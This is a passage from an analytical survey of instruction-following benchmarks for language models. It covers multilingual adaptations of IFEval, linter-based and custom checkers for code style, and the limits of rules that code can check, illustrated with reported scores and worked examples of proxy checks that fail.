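Dropping constraints that don't apply to a language can change a model's score even if its ability stays the same. Suppose a model satisfies 60 percent of 10 constraints on letter case and 90 percent of 90 others, so its English score is 87 percent. In a language without letter case, only the 90 others remain, and the model scores 90 percent if it follows them equally well. For a fair comparison, the English score should also use only those 90. Letter case accounts for 89 of IFEval's 834 constraints, so the effect can be noticeable.

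Test makers can also drop rules that would still work in the new language. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a version of IFEval in 30 languages, gives Chinese and Greek as examples of scripts where capital-letter rules don't apply, but Greek does have capital letters.

A second fix is to replace the constraint with one that suits the language, such as limiting characters instead of words in Japanese. This gives a more useful test of Japanese, but a 400-character limit may be easier or harder to meet than a 200-word limit in English, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

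Jayakumar and colleagues kept the rules on capital letters but added "Respond in English." to the translated prompts. The original checkers still work, but the model must now read one language and write another. For Hindi, the average gap from English was 28 points on the capital-letter constraints and 11 to 16 points on the other kinds. Some responses were in the prompt's language, and others were in English but broke the rule on capitals.

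The third repair keeps the constraint and rewrites the checker. Jayakumar and colleagues replaced IFEval's text-splitting tools with a library made for Indic languages. The checkers in *MaXIFE* allow for Bengali numerals and for the wider punctuation marks used in Chinese and Japanese. This repair is the best basis for comparing languages if the checkers are equally accurate in each one. Even then, the same word count can require different amounts of content. "In my house" is one word in Finnish, "talossani", so 300 Finnish words usually convey more than 300 English ones.

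### Constraints that exist only in one language

Translated tests miss instructions that make sense only in the target language. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) includes such instructions for French, Japanese and Spanish. A native speaker of each language removed unsuitable IFEval constraints, added language-specific ones and wrote checkers for them. The test has 235 French, 172 Japanese and 115 Spanish prompts.

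Eight models did very well on some of the local constraints, averaging 98.2 percent on adding missing accents to French text and 100 percent on including a question in Spanish. But they averaged only 14.3 percent when told not to use katakana, the Japanese script used mainly for foreign words. Every model failed every prompt that required using "ñ" a set number of times.

The result for "ñ" comes from only four prompts. Dussolle and colleagues contrast it with high English scores on tasks such as using the letter "c" at least 60 times. The comparison is loose because their example for "ñ" requires exactly five uses, and an exact count is harder to hit than a minimum. "Ñ" is also much rarer in Spanish than "c" is in English.

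Some failures occur when a constraint conflicts with normal spelling. In one French prompt, the model must name the hormone that declines during menopause without using the character "œ". GPT-4o answered "œstrogène", which is the right hormone in its usual spelling but contains the banned character. The model could have written "oestrogène".

The local constraints also explain much of the gap between Japanese and English. These are strict scores, in percent:

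| Model | English IFEval | Japanese, all constraints | Japanese, constraints shared with IFEval | Japanese, local constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.7 | 75.7 | 84.8 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 77.0 | 81.2 | 70.5 |

o1 and Claude both scored about 11 points lower in Japanese than in English. On the shared constraints alone, the gap falls to about 2 points for o1 and 7 for Claude. Even this comparison is approximate, because the English scores still include rules on case and word counts that the Japanese test leaves out.

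One part of *IndicIFEval* starts from local text instead of translated prompts. The researchers searched a collection of Indic writing for passages that already met a constraint, such as having five sentences or using a certain word twice. Gemini 2.5 then wrote a prompt that the passage could plausibly answer. This ensures that the keywords occur naturally in the language and the required counts are reasonable. The prompts differ in every language and have no English version, so the scores can't show which language a model handles best.

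The rankings on the two parts are very different. These are average loose scores at prompt level, in percent:

| Model | Translated prompts | Prompts from local text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.0 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 64.1 |

It would be surprising if Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, followed instructions in these languages better than Gemini 3 Pro. The models may differ in writing style, such as how often they use headings that a sentence splitter miscounts. Someone who knows the languages would have to read Gemini's failed responses to find out.

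### Giving zero for the wrong language

The Arabic test in *Jais 2* combines prompts adapted from IFEval with new ones about Arabic, such as instructions to add the vowel marks that writers usually leave out. A response scores zero if it is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive.

The language rule is useful because an English answer to an Arabic prompt can still pass checks for three bullet points, valid JSON and no Arabic commas. Without the rule, a model that always answered in English could get a decent score on the Arabic tests while being useless to someone who reads only Arabic.

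The disadvantage is that one score now mixes different failures. The results suggest how large this effect might be:

| Model | English prompts passed | Arabic prompts passed | Arabic constraints satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 70.8 | 66.6 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.2 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 77.1 | 31.9 | 35.4 |
| Jais-adapted 7B | 36.9 | 22.5 | 33.9 |

Falcon-H1 and Jais-adapted satisfied similar shares of the Arabic constraints, but Falcon-H1 passed many more whole prompts. Its failures must have been concentrated in fewer responses, as they would be if many responses scored zero on every constraint. Falcon-H1 may therefore follow Arabic instructions fairly well when it answers in Arabic. Publishing the share of responses that scored zero, and the overall score without them, would show whether this is right.

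The rule also makes some errors more serious. If a language identifier mislabels a short answer or one full of foreign names, the response loses credit for every constraint. A limit on repetition has to allow for song refrains and for prompts that require a word many times. The English scores come from the standard IFEval, which has no such general rule, so part of the gap between the two languages could be due to the scoring.

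### How much of the gap comes from the model?

Models usually score lower in languages with less text available for training. *MaXIFE* tests models in 23 languages with the same 795 questions, which contain 1,667 constraints per language. Code checks 32 of its 47 constraint types, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the others, such as tone. With partial credit, GPT-4o scored 86.2 percent in English, 69.0 in Telugu and 39.5 in Quechua. It scored 89.6 in Swedish, which the researchers couldn't explain.

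One way to separate the causes is to change the language of the prompt and keep the language of the answer. *MaXIFE* did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Languages | Prompt in the same language as the answer | Prompt in English |
|---|---|---|
| Much training text | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Medium amount | 58.7 | 67.0 |
| Little | 31.5 | 52.7 |

With English prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from 36.5 to 15.9 points, so more than half of the gap seems to come from the prompts, either because the model understood them poorly or the translations were bad. The rest could come from how the model writes its answers or from the checkers. The prompts probably account for less of the gap in other models, since the researchers chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for the full experiment after it gained the most from English prompts in a small trial.

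Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of translation by running 25 models on two versions of the prompts in five languages. One version was machine-translated. The other was localized, which included replacing names and topics with familiar ones, such as Diwali for Thanksgiving in India. They report that machine translation underestimates accuracy by 7 to 22 percent, a figure that Jayakumar and colleagues repeat. But the averages in their detailed results show much smaller differences. These are the percentages of prompts passed:

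| Language | Localized | Machine-translated |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Chinese | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| Malay | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| Spanish | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Yoruba | 22.1 | 19.8 |

In Malay and Spanish, models did slightly better on machine-translated prompts than on localized ones. Individual models varied more: in Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points higher on localized prompts, while GPT-4o scored 5.1 points lower. Localization raised the average Spanish score by 7.8 points when constraints were scored individually, which is hard to reconcile with the small loss at prompt level. Localization explains little of the gap between Yoruba and the other languages. Translation errors could still explain some of it, because the localized prompts also started as machine translations and may have kept some of the same errors.

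The best model's score limits how many prompts can be impossible to pass. *IndicIFEval* has 321 translated prompts that reviewers accepted in all 14 languages. Gemini 3 Pro passed 93.2 percent of them in Punjabi, so at most 22 can be impossible in that language. Llama 3.1 8B passed 35.8 percent in Punjabi and 81.6 percent in English. Impossible prompts would explain only about 7 points of that 46-point gap. Most of the rest probably reflects the model's weaker Punjabi, although a checker could also suit one model's style better than another's.

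We can infer much less about Yoruba from the same reasoning. The best model in Zeng and colleagues' test passed only about 55 percent of the localized Yoruba prompts, so up to about 45 percent could be impossible.

For strong models and widely used languages, the remaining gap with English can be too small to interpret. GPT-5 passed 95.0 percent of the 321 prompts in English and 92.8 percent in Hindi, a difference of seven prompts that a few mistranslated keywords could explain.

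Native speakers can measure checker errors by reading samples of passed and failed responses in each language. *MaXIFE* compared its model judge with human graders this way and found 97.3 percent agreement for languages with the most training text and 94.6 percent for those with the least. Comparing the code checkers with human graders would show how much to correct each language's score.

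## How are style rules for program code checked?

Program code is less ambiguous than ordinary prose, where a checker often has to guess where a sentence ends or what counts as a word. Every programming language has a formal grammar, so a parser can turn a program into a syntax tree, an outline that records each function, variable and loop. A checker can use this tree to find every variable name reliably. A computer can also run the program and compare its results with the correct ones.

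A linter is a program that checks code for breaches of style rules, such as lines that are too long or functions without documentation. Software teams had style rules and linters before language models could write code, so researchers can put an existing rule in a prompt and run a linter on the response.

### Code that works and code written as asked

Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function, `average_price`, that returns the average of a list of prices, or 0 if the list is empty. Variable names may contain only lowercase letters and underscores, and no line may exceed 79 characters. A model returns this:

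```
def average_price(prices):
    numberOfPrices = len(prices)
    return sum(prices) / numberOfPrices if numberOfPrices > 0 else 0  # an empty list averages 0
```

The function returns 3 for the prices 2 and 4, and 0 for an empty list, so it passes a test of each case. But `numberOfPrices` contains capital letters and the last line has 96 characters, so the response breaks both constraints. This version gives the same results and satisfies both:

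```
def average_price(prices):
    count = len(prices)
    if count == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(prices) / count
```

A function that always returned 0 could also satisfy both constraints, but it would fail the test with 2 and 4. Coding tests therefore need one score for whether the code works and another for whether it follows the instructions.

### Taking the rules from a linter

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; first released as *Vibe Checker*) introduces VeriCode, a list of 30 rules for code. Ruff, a popular linter for Python, checks 27 of them. The researchers started from Ruff's more than 800 rules, merged those that overlapped, and dropped those that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed more than 90 percent of the time without writing worse code. They also added some rules on documentation outside the code.

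The line-length checker runs Ruff with only the line-length rule switched on and the limit as a setting. If Ruff reports nothing, the code passes. Other rules limit the number of branches in a function, such as "if" statements and loops, or require a particular format for docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions.

A linter reports only breaches, so this kind of checker can't distinguish code that follows a rule from code to which the rule doesn't apply. An empty program, for example, passes any limit on line length because it has no long lines. To avoid irrelevant rules, Zhong and colleagues had a language model choose five suitable ones for each problem. Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of its choices and found them all relevant and free of conflicts.

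They added the rules to 1,140 everyday programming problems and 1,055 contest problems, all of which already had tests for correct results. These are the percentages for four models on the contest problems, with all five rules in the prompt. The third column is calculated from the percentage losses the paper reports.

| Model | Code works, no style rules | Code works, five style rules | Follows all five rules |
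|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3 | 83.2 | 29.6 |
| o4-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5 | 71.5 | 66.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 35.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most problems but followed all the rules less often than GPT-5 did. With five rules added, the 31 models in the study produced about 6 or 7 percent fewer working solutions on average, although none of the rules changed what the code had to do.

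The tests can cause some of this loss. For example, one rule requires a newer set of Python functions for handling files, but some tests replace the older `open` function with a stand-in so that they don't need a real file. A solution that follows the rule bypasses the stand-in and fails because the file doesn't exist. Zhong and colleagues advise against using the rule on such problems. This conflict can explain little of the average loss, because rules of this kind make up only about 2 percent of those added to the everyday problems and almost none of those added to the contest problems.

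Models followed documentation rules least often. On the everyday problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 52.3 percent of these rules, compared with 90.3 percent of coding style rules and 99.4 percent of error-handling rules.

The paper also compared these scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. A blend of the two scores matched the coding ratings better than either score alone. This is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers tried every weighting from 0 to 100 percent, so the best blend could not do worse than either score. A more informative result is that, on the everyday problems, the rule-following score alone predicted the order of the ratings better than the score for working code did. On the contest problems, the score for working code was the better predictor.

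### Separate checkers for each problem

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFEvalCode*, didn't rely on a standard linter. Their test has about 800 problems in eight programming languages, each with an English and a Chinese version. Every problem has two checking programs. One runs the code on test cases, and the other checks whether it follows the instructions, which may concern variable names, the number of lines or the algorithm. These are some of the English results, in percent:

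| Model | Code works | Code follows the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.1 | 18.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.5 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 25.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.4 | 18.0 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at following instructions about code than at writing code that works. The size of that gap depends on how difficult the researchers made the problems and the instructions, and the small Qwen3 4B did better at following instructions than at writing working code. The table gives better evidence that the two abilities differ, because GPT-4.1 wrote working code more than twice as often as Qwen3 4B but scored only five points higher on following instructions.

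The C# results suggest a problem with the checkers. Every model scored between 1.9 and 6.8 percent on following instructions in that language, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a model with half a billion parameters. The instructions may have been too hard for all of them, but a checker that fails good code would also produce low scores. The published table also has some errors, since it gives Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B identical scores in every language.

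Newer models do far better. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 satisfied every constraint in 85.7 percent of IFEvalCode's prompts. The test setup must differ somewhat from the original, because Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 28.0 percent in this test and 16.0 percent in Yang and colleagues' table. That 12-point difference is much too small to explain GPT-5.2's lead over the models of early 2025.

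### Proving that the constraints can be met

The same paper introduces IFCodeBench, a test whose constraints come from templates. One template reads "The length of variable names {comparison} exceed {length} characters", where the first blank takes "must" or "must not" and the second takes a number. Each template has a checker that examines the program's syntax tree.

Constraints on code can conflict in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a rule on how to name intermediate variables is incompatible with a ban on using any. Huang and colleagues therefore add constraints one at a time to a problem that already has a working solution. A language model revises the solution to satisfy each new constraint. The new constraint stays only if the revised program passes the tests for correct results and the checkers for every constraint so far.

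The finished problem comes with a program that solves it, which is better evidence that the constraints are compatible than a model's opinion. But the program can't show whether a checker misses violations of its rule.

### Turning a project's written rules into code

Many software projects publish rules for contributors that a general linter doesn't fully cover. Django, a tool for building websites, requires its tests to use the function `assertIs` to check whether something is true or false. In one experiment, a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run commands) fixed a Django bug and passed every test, but it broke the project's rule by using `assertTrue` instead of `assertIs`.

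*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce SWE-CC, a test based on the written rules of 12 open-source Python projects. Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 rules from the projects' guides. The researchers kept the 823 that were mandatory and checkable by a program, and the model then wrote a checker for each.

Every checker has a precondition, which selects the work that the rule covers, and a postcondition, which tests each selected item. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message (the description of a saved set of changes) to 71 characters. The precondition for this rule selects every commit the agent made, and the postcondition counts the characters in the first line of its message.

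| Agent's work | Precondition selects | Postcondition finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commit with a 41-character first line | The commit | 41 is within the limit | Satisfied |
| A commit with a 93-character first line | The commit | 93 is over the limit | Violated |
| No commit | Nothing | Nothing to test | Inapplicable |

The third row solves the problem of the empty program, because a rule that never applied doesn't count as a rule followed.

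The checkers also have to separate the agent's work from code that was already there. An agent that repairs one function shouldn't lose credit for a long line that someone else wrote. Formatting rules therefore apply only to the lines that the agent changed. If a project specifies a linter, the checker runs it on the code before and after the agent's changes and scores the difference.

### Exact and approximate checkers

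Dang and colleagues call a checker exact if it can determine for certain whether a rule was followed. For example, a program can count the characters in a commit message to check whether it meets SymPy's limit. A checker is approximate if the project's documentation leaves some room for interpretation and the program has to look for a visible sign of what the rule requires. SWE-CC has 294 exact checkers and 529 approximate ones.

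Django's rule on commit messages needs both kinds of check. The first line must be in the past tense and end with a period. The check for the period is exact. For the past tense, the checker accepts a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms, such as "made" and "wrote". It correctly accepts "Added a test for empty lists." and rejects "Add a test for empty lists.", but it wrongly accepts "Speed up the test for empty lists." because "speed" ends in "-ed".

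Such mistakes were rare. The researchers compared the checker's verdicts with a reader's on 3,661 commit messages, and the two agreed on 99.6 percent. Most of the 14 disagreements occurred because Django's messages often open with "Fixed" and a ticket number, and the checker accepted that verb even when the description after it was in the wrong form.

Other approximate checkers have a harder task. Astropy, an astronomy project, writes "astropy" for its software package and "Astropy" for the project. The checker for this rule accepts either spelling anywhere because it can't determine whether a sentence refers to the package or the project.

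Two people with software engineering experience independently reviewed 150 of the 823 checkers. They assessed whether the code matched the written rule, whether the precondition selected the right work, whether the postcondition gave the right results on examples, and whether the label "exact" or "approximate" was correct. They agreed on 94.0 percent of the checkers they reviewed. Their average acceptance rate, adjusted for project size, was 87.2 percent, plus or minus about five points.

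That implies roughly 100 of the 823 checkers are faulty. The most common fault was a precondition that was too broad, so a checker can mark an agent as breaking a rule that didn't apply. Dang and colleagues left the rejected checkers in the test, so the published scores include those checkers' errors. Using only the exact checkers changed the models' overall scores by at most 4.7 points but changed the order of some models.

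### What the SWE-CC scores show about style

Dang and colleagues ran four models on 500 bug-fixing tasks, using two agent programs. The agents fixed between 74.6 and 94.4 percent of the bugs but violated 43.1 percent of the rules that applied to their work. About half of the violations concerned how the agents worked, such as failing to run the tests before a commit, so the 43.1 percent figure is a poor guide to the quality of the code itself.

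The results by type of rule are more useful here. They show the percentage of applicable rules that agents followed when using mini-SWE-agent, one of the agent programs. The agents had to look up the rules on the project's website in one setup and had a file listing them in the other.

| Type of rule | Agent looks up the rules | Agent has a list of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.0 | 85.1 |
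| Tests and test style | 67.4 | 71.4 |
| Documentation | 62.7 | 61.1 |
| Commits | 59.9 | 87.0 |

The agents followed most of the language style rules whether or not they had the list. When they had to look up the rules, they tried to open a project's guide in only 28.9 percent of runs, so most of their 84.0 percent compliance with the style rules must have come from habits that happened to match. The list made a large difference for commit conventions, which differ more between projects.

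In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish following a rule from behaving that way by default. They ran coding tasks without a given rule to see what models did, then labeled the rule as matching or opposing that behavior. When these runs were inconclusive, they relied mostly on existing labels. All 12 models in the main test did worse on rules that opposed their defaults than they did overall, by an average of 5.8 points. Among rules that code alone could check, the gap was 13.1 points.

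If a model writes Python variables in lowercase when told to, that is weak evidence of instruction following, because most Python code uses lowercase variable names anyway. Requiring capitals in the middle of names, as in `numberOfPrices`, would be a better test.

### Which rules still go to a model judge

In Harness-IF, a program alone decided only 13.3 percent of the verdicts. GPT-5.2 judged the rest, either by itself or together with a program. Many of the rules concern an agent's procedure, but some concern the code it writes.

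*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 software projects in which a user adds and changes requirements over about seven turns. It divides style rules into layout, naming and "paradigm", which covers the choice of programming pattern and bans on over-engineering. Scripts written by a language model check objective rules, such as a required keyword or an exact number of lines. A judge agent, which can open the project's files and run commands, checks rules that are subjective or complicated to check, including those on paradigm.

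A ban on over-engineering is difficult to check with code. A parser can count the classes in a program, but whether six classes are too many depends on what the program has to do and how it is likely to grow. A checker can enforce "no more than three classes", but that is a different rule and would fail some sensible designs. Similarly, code can confirm that the variable name `data_two` is in lowercase, but not that a reader can tell from it what the variable contains.

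Dang and colleagues excluded from SWE-CC any rule whose failure condition they couldn't state without a word like "reasonably" or "appropriate". They also decided against using a model as a judge because it might score the same work differently the second time.

It is unclear how much less accurate a judge model is than a script. In MTAC-IFBench, people checked 400 verdicts on constraints and agreed with 92.1 percent of the scripts' verdicts and 92.4 percent of the judge agent's. The judge did about as well as the scripts, although on different rules. In Harness-IF, an earlier version of the judging method agreed with people only 69.0 percent of the time, and changing the judge model left 62.1 percent of 116 verdicts the same.

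## Which instructions can code not check?

Zhou and colleagues limited IFEval to instructions that code can check, and gave two examples of what they left out. One was to write in a funny tone, because careful readers can disagree about whether a text is funny. The other was "generate detailed reasoning processes but do not overexplain", which sets a lower and an upper limit on detail without giving a number for either. The right limits also depend on the reader, since a student may need a step that a mathematician finds tedious.

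Both examples have an unclear standard. But a simple program also can't check many instructions that are perfectly clear.

### Six reasons a check can fail

Vague standards are the most familiar problem, though some are vaguer than others. When Canaverde and colleagues collected constraints from real chats for SEQUOR, they tried to remove the subjective ones. They paired each constraint with 100 tasks, had small models respond, and asked three model judges whether each response followed the constraint. They kept a constraint only if all three judges gave the same verdict on at least 70 percent of the tasks. They give "Write a creative response" as an example of a subjective constraint, but "All responses must be snarky" passed this filter. The judges mostly agreed on which responses were snarky, although it would be hard to write a short program that detects snark. The judges may still be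 wrong when they agree, since all three may make the same mistake.

Other instructions have a clear standard that depends on meaning. Suppose a phone company tells its chatbot never to mention Apple, even indirectly. A program that searches for "Apple" would miss "the company that makes the iPhone" and wrongly fail a reply that gives the address of a store in Apple Valley, California. Adding "iPhone" to the search would catch the first phrase but still miss others, such as "our rival in Cupertino".

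*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that turns a user's corrections of a coding agent into lasting rules, gives a similar example from programming. A user tells the agent to preserve comments that explain the reason for a workaround. The agent later changes the comment "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections" to "Legacy proxy drops idle connections; retry once." The agent has obeyed, because the new comment still gives the reason, but a program that searched for the original sentence would fail it.

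A checker may also need facts that aren't in the response. If a user asks for a summary that cites only real papers, a program can check that every reference has an author, a year and a title, but an invented reference can have all three. A checker connected to a database of publications would catch many invented references. It would also reject real papers that the database lacks, and its result for the same response could change whenever someone updated the database.

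Code can't always check instructions about how a model should reach its answer, because following them may not change the output. For example, a user may ask a model to check its arithmetic twice before answering. The model can give an identical answer whether it checks once or twice, and adding "I checked this twice" doesn't prove that it did. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) tests constraints on the reasoning approach and groups them with tone and structure as "soft" constraints. A reader can judge whether the model followed such a constraint if it writes out its steps, but not if it gives only the answer.

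Agents leave more evidence because software can record each command they run. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected instructions from 50 real agent applications for *AGENTIF*. Some restrict which tools the agent may use, and a log of its actions could show whether it complied.

Conditional instructions can also be hard to check because code may not be able to tell whether the condition holds. If a system prompt reads "If the user seems upset, apologize", a program can look for an apology, but it must first determine whether the user is upset. An upset user might write "This is the third time I've written to you", which contains no angry words. A test can include labels written in advance that mark which users are upset, but a checker that runs during real conversations has no such labels. Qi and colleagues report that about 42.6 percent of the constraints in real agent applications are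 conditional, though code can check some of these completely, such as a rule that requires the word "paper" if the output exceeds 100 words.

Finally, the user may never state the rule. Someone requesting a farewell card for a colleague who has lost a job doesn't expect a joke about unemployment, but the prompt doesn't ban one, so code has no rule to check. Some prompts imply a rule through examples. If every date in a prompt's sample entries has the form 2026-12-05, the model should probably use that format too, and code can check this once a person has noticed the pattern.

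Users may also state a rule only after a model has broken it. From one user's sessions with coding agents, Zhou, Guo and colleagues extracted 142 cases in which a correction matched something the agent had done. One correction, in paraphrase, reads "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Once the user has stated that rule, a program can list the files the agent added, but it may not be able to identify which ones the user wants to keep.

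### Objective rules that code can't check

Whether a response follows an instruction can be objective even when no test on its characters can determine it. For example, a response that says "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987" breaks an instruction to include only true statements, but that sentence would pass a ban on commas, a ten-word limit or a requirement to mention Berlin. A checker that required "1989" would catch this error but accept "The Berlin Wall survived the protests of 1989", which is also false.

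A program can give consistent results on a subjective question. For example, a program that labels a response funny if it contains "haha" will always label the same response the same way. But it only checks for that string, and readers will still disagree about whether the response is funny.

### Exact, approximate and open rules

Dang and colleagues divided their checkers for program code into exact and approximate ones. The same division works for rules about ordinary text, with a third category for open rules, where a program has no useful sign to look for.

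| Category | Instruction | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Use at most 150 words | Count the words, once the test has defined a word |
| Approximate | Avoid the passive voice | Look for a form of "be" before a participle, which wrongly flags "she was tired" and misses "he got fired" |
| Open | Be creative | Nothing useful |

Whether code can check an instruction can depend on what information the checker has. *WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) collected prompts from real users, one of whom wanted restaurant descriptions copied from an article and added "Do not paraphrase". A program that has the article can check this by comparing the text word for word, even though the rule seems to be about meaning. One of Qi and colleagues' examples requires an abstract of at least 100 words. Counting the words is easy, but the program must first find where the abstract begins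 and ends, which may take some understanding of the text if the response has no headings.

Rewriting a rule can also make it easier to check, but it changes the rule. For example, a limit on the number of classes might replace a ban on over-engineering. Zhou, Guo and colleagues designed their system to avoid such substitutions. It uses code to check only three kinds of rule: required fields in a JSON reply, explicit word limits, and exact values in an action, file or reply. Other rules go to a model judge or remain as unchecked guidance, and the system sets aside any rule whose meaning is unclear.

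### Why proxies fail

A proxy is a feature that code can measure and that stands in for what the user actually wants. For "write for children", a checker could use a readability formula. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade at which a reader could follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Code could pass a text for eight-year-olds if its reading grade level is 3 or lower. For "be polite", it could pass a reply that contains "please" or "thank you" and no word from a list of insults. For "cite only real papers", it could require every reference to have an author, a year and a title. Each of these proxies can pass a response that disobeys the instruction and fail one that obeys it.

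| Instruction | Passes but disobeys | Obeys but fails |
|---|---|---|
| Write for eight-year-olds | "Sell the bond short. Buy a put on it. If the spread is wide, roll the hedge." | "The caterpillar ate and ate. Then it turned into a beautiful butterfly." |
| Be polite | "Please stop wasting our time. Thank you for proving that you can't read." | "I'd be glad to help. Could you send me your order number?" |
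| Cite only real papers | An invented paper with an author, a year and a title | "Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA" |

The trading advice has three sentences and 17 words, all of one syllable. Its grade is 0.39 × 5.67 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59, or about −1.6, so the formula rates it as suitable for the youngest readers. The caterpillar text has two sentences, 12 words and 20 syllables, which gives a grade of 6.4. No cutoff corrects both verdicts, because any cutoff high enough to pass the caterpillar text also passes the trading advice. The formula measures the length of words and sentences, but a child would struggle with the trading advice because they don't know what a bond or a hedge is.

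A longer list of insults wouldn't fix the politeness check either. Every word in "proving that you can't read" is ordinary, and banning any of them would make many polite replies fail. Removing the requirement for "please" or "thank you" would let the helpful reply pass, but also a curt "No."

Proxies can still be useful for ordinary text, because writing with short words and sentences is often easier to read and few replies use "please" in an insult. A readability score may therefore help compare two large sets of responses on average, even though it misjudges some individual responses.

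### How common are these instructions?

Lior and colleagues collected 7,523 tasks that users wrote on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models. The tasks contain 24,731 distinct constraints, which give some idea of what people ask for. GPT-4o extracted the constraints, and DeepSeek-V3 sorted them into eight types. The most common types were things to include or avoid and topics to emphasize, and the least common was editing. The examples below come from the paper's definitions of the types.

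| Type | Example | Can code check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | End a blog post with a call to action | Approximately |
| Focus or emphasis | Focus on a policy's economic impact | No |
| Style and tone | Use a playful tone to engage children | No |
| Persona and role | Write from the point of view of a tree | No |
| Quality | Make sure the information is accurate and up to date | Not without outside facts |
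| Length | Use no more than 150 words | Yes |
| Format and structure | Write five paragraphs, each on a separate aspect | The number of paragraphs, but not their topics |
| Editing | Correct any grammatical errors | Approximately, with a grammar tool |

A constraint's type alone doesn't determine whether code can check it. The "include or avoid" type covers both required keywords, which are easy to find, and a call to action, which can take many forms. Xu and colleagues point out that real requests often mix format constraints with semantic instructions. The rule on five paragraphs mixes the two in a single constraint.

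By a rough count, six of the example prompts in Lior and colleagues' paper contain 18 constraints. Code could check about four of these exactly: the 16-line length of a poem, a 150-word limit, a fixed layout, and the ban on paraphrasing the restaurant descriptions. Perhaps six more leave a sign that code could look for, such as the words "black spots" in a poem about a puppy that has them. The other eight or so need a reader, including instructions to act as a yoga coach and to be professional and encouraging.

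This count is only illustrative, because the researchers chose the prompts to show the variety of the collection, and another person might sort a few of the constraints differently. The collection leaves out coding tasks and keeps only the 10 percent of the remaining prompts that a model most confidently identified as tasks with constraints, so it doesn't represent everything people ask.

Some long and complicated instructions are easy for code to check. One user in the collection wanted a study plan that spread 16 courses evenly over four semesters. Each course had to come in a later semester than its prerequisites, and some courses were available only in fall or only in spring. Code can check all of these rules exactly if the plan is in a format it can read. None of IFEval's 25 constraint types covers them, so someone would have to write a checker for this one prompt.

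With coding agents, a lack of evidence can be a bigger problem than vague wording. Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested how well their system could tell which of 31 clearly specified rules it could check. For 19 rules, the event the system could observe, such as an action or a reply, didn't contain enough evidence for a reliable verdict, and the system correctly declined to create a check. It created checks for 11 of the other 12 rules, and 8 of those checks passed every test case. This was a small diagnostic set, so the 61 percent of rules that lacked enough evidence isn't an estimate of how common such rules are in practice.

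The system can use either code or a model to check a rule, so a model judge couldn't check the 19 rules either. The workaround comment shows how this can happen. If the record includes only the edited file, neither a program nor a person can tell whether the agent removed an explanation. Saving the original file would solve that problem.

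## Does testing only what code can check skew the measure?

The streetlight effect occurs when a field studies what is easy to measure instead of what its researchers want to know. Surge AI (2025) makes this complaint about IFEval, writing that the benchmark "shaped itself around the evaluation method". Its example is a prompt that asks for a research proposal on how language changes over time but bans the letter "c", which rules out "communication", "syntactic" and "change". Surge has an interest here, because it helped Meta build AdvancedIF, a rival test that uses a model judge.

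The complaint amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Test makers choose constraints because code can check them easily.
2. Constraints chosen this way mostly concern surface form, such as length, layout and required words.
3. A model can be good at form and bad at the rest of what people ask for, or the reverse.
4. A score on such a test therefore misstates how well a model follows instructions.

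### Are the constraints about form?

The first premise is true by design for both IFEval and IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation, since many constraints in real use have no easily verified answer. They also acknowledge that their own constraints can seem "unnatural or contrived".

The second premise is mostly true. Nearly all of IFEval's 25 types concern length, wording, letter case or layout. *VerIF* (2025), a method for training models on constraints, uses code only for length, format and keywords and leaves everything else to a model. But code can check more than form. IFBench's task of listing capitals sorted by latitude requires factual knowledge, and coding tests run the program to see whether it works. Constraints on form are popular partly because many of them, such as word limits, can be added to almost any request.

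Real users do set word limits and ask for fixed layouts, so Surge exaggerates when it also claims that the instructions people give and those that Python can verify have "almost no overlap". In the small sample of real prompts from Lior and colleagues' collection, code could check about four of 18 constraints exactly.

### Passing the constraint without answering the request

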